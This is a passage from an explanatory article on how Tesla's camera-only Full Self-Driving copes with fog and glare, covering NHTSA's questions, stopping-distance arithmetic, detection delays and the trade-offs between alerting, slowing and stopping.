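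Averaging works best on random disturbances, such as noise or an insect crossing the lens. Persistent errors require another source of evidence, such as radar, because radio waves pass through fog and dust far better than visible light does. If the radar reports a vehicle where the cameras show empty road, something is wrong, even if the camera software reports high confidence. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the agency regards as relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

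### Time to react

A correct alarm can still come too late to help, because the car keeps moving as delays add up. For each kind of poor visibility, NHTSA asks Tesla how long FSD takes to recognise an obscuring condition after it comes into view, how long it then takes to issue an alert, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement.

The distance a car needs to stop is

D = vT + v² / (2a)

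Here v is the car's speed, T is the total delay before braking and a is the car's deceleration. In a hypothetical case, detection takes one second, the driver needs another three to look up, understand the scene and start braking, and the car then slows at 6 m/s². From 100 km/h, the car travels 111 m before the brakes go on and 64 m afterwards, 175 m in all.

If the driver can see only 60 m through the fog, that alarm is little use for avoiding a stationary vehicle, because after a four-second delay the car could stop within 60 m only from 43 km/h or less. A system that detected the vehicle itself and braked after half a second could stop in that distance from 86 km/h. But it would have to detect the vehicle at 60 m, and in the crashes revealed by Tesla's replies, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

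Averaging adds to the delay, and a longer average adds more. Three consecutive frames at 30 frames a second take a tenth of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels about 3 m. A detector that waited for a complete ten-second window would report after the car had travelled 278 m, well beyond its stopping distance. Checks that use a VLM fall between these two. VAUQ, for instance, takes 0.73 seconds per answer, which would add about 20 m.

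How much delay is acceptable also depends on how quickly the corruption begins. Fog that thickens over several minutes leaves time to average over many frames and warn the driver well before the image becomes useless. Low sun can blind a camera within a second as the car comes round a bend. A detector that averages over many frames will work in gradual fog but react too late to sudden glare, so a car probably needs both a slow average and a fast one, each with its own threshold.

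### Warning, slowing and stopping

Stopping a car that can't see has its own risks. In fog, the driver behind can't see well either and may be relying on the car ahead to keep moving, so stopping in a traffic lane is most dangerous in the weather that sets off the alarm. A false alarm that makes a car brake hard on a clear road creates danger with no benefit.

Whether a fallback is worth its own risk depends on the probability p that the system really can't drive safely. Let H be the expected harm from driving on in that state, and F the harm that the fallback itself can be expected to cause. If the fallback prevents all of H, it is worth using when

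p > F / H

Suppose H is 100 in arbitrary units, slowing down gently has an F of 5, and stopping in the lane has an F of 50. Slowing down is justified once p exceeds 5%, and stopping once it exceeds 50%. After an alarm from the invented detector, p is at most 32%, because only 32% of its alarms involve a degraded image. That is too low to justify stopping, but slowing down would be justified even if only 11% of the alarms pointed to a real need for fallback.

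These numbers are made up, and a real fallback never prevents all the harm, but the example shows why a single alarm level is a poor fit for a car. A detector too unreliable to justify stopping in a traffic lane may be good enough to justify slowing down. If the manufacturer uses it only to trigger a full stop, they will have to set the threshold so high that the detector misses many cases where slowing down would have helped.

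Drivers will learn to ignore a visual alert that gives seven false alarms an hour, and it will then no longer protect them on the rare occasion when it is right. The car therefore should not show one at the slightest sign of trouble, even though an alert is the least disruptive fallback. Making the alert less obtrusive, as Tesla did in 2024, would make false alarms less annoying, but drivers would also be more likely to miss a real one. NHTSA's questions could reveal whether false alarms were Tesla's reason for the change.

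Slowing down also reduces how far the car needs to see. In the earlier example, a car with a four-second delay needed 175 m to stop from 100 km/h but only 60 m from 43 km/h. A signal that only classifies the image as degraded or not doesn't give the car enough information to choose a speed. The car could instead use an estimate of how far away its cameras can still make out a vehicle or a pedestrian, and slow down as fog thickens, long before it had to stop or wake anyone up.
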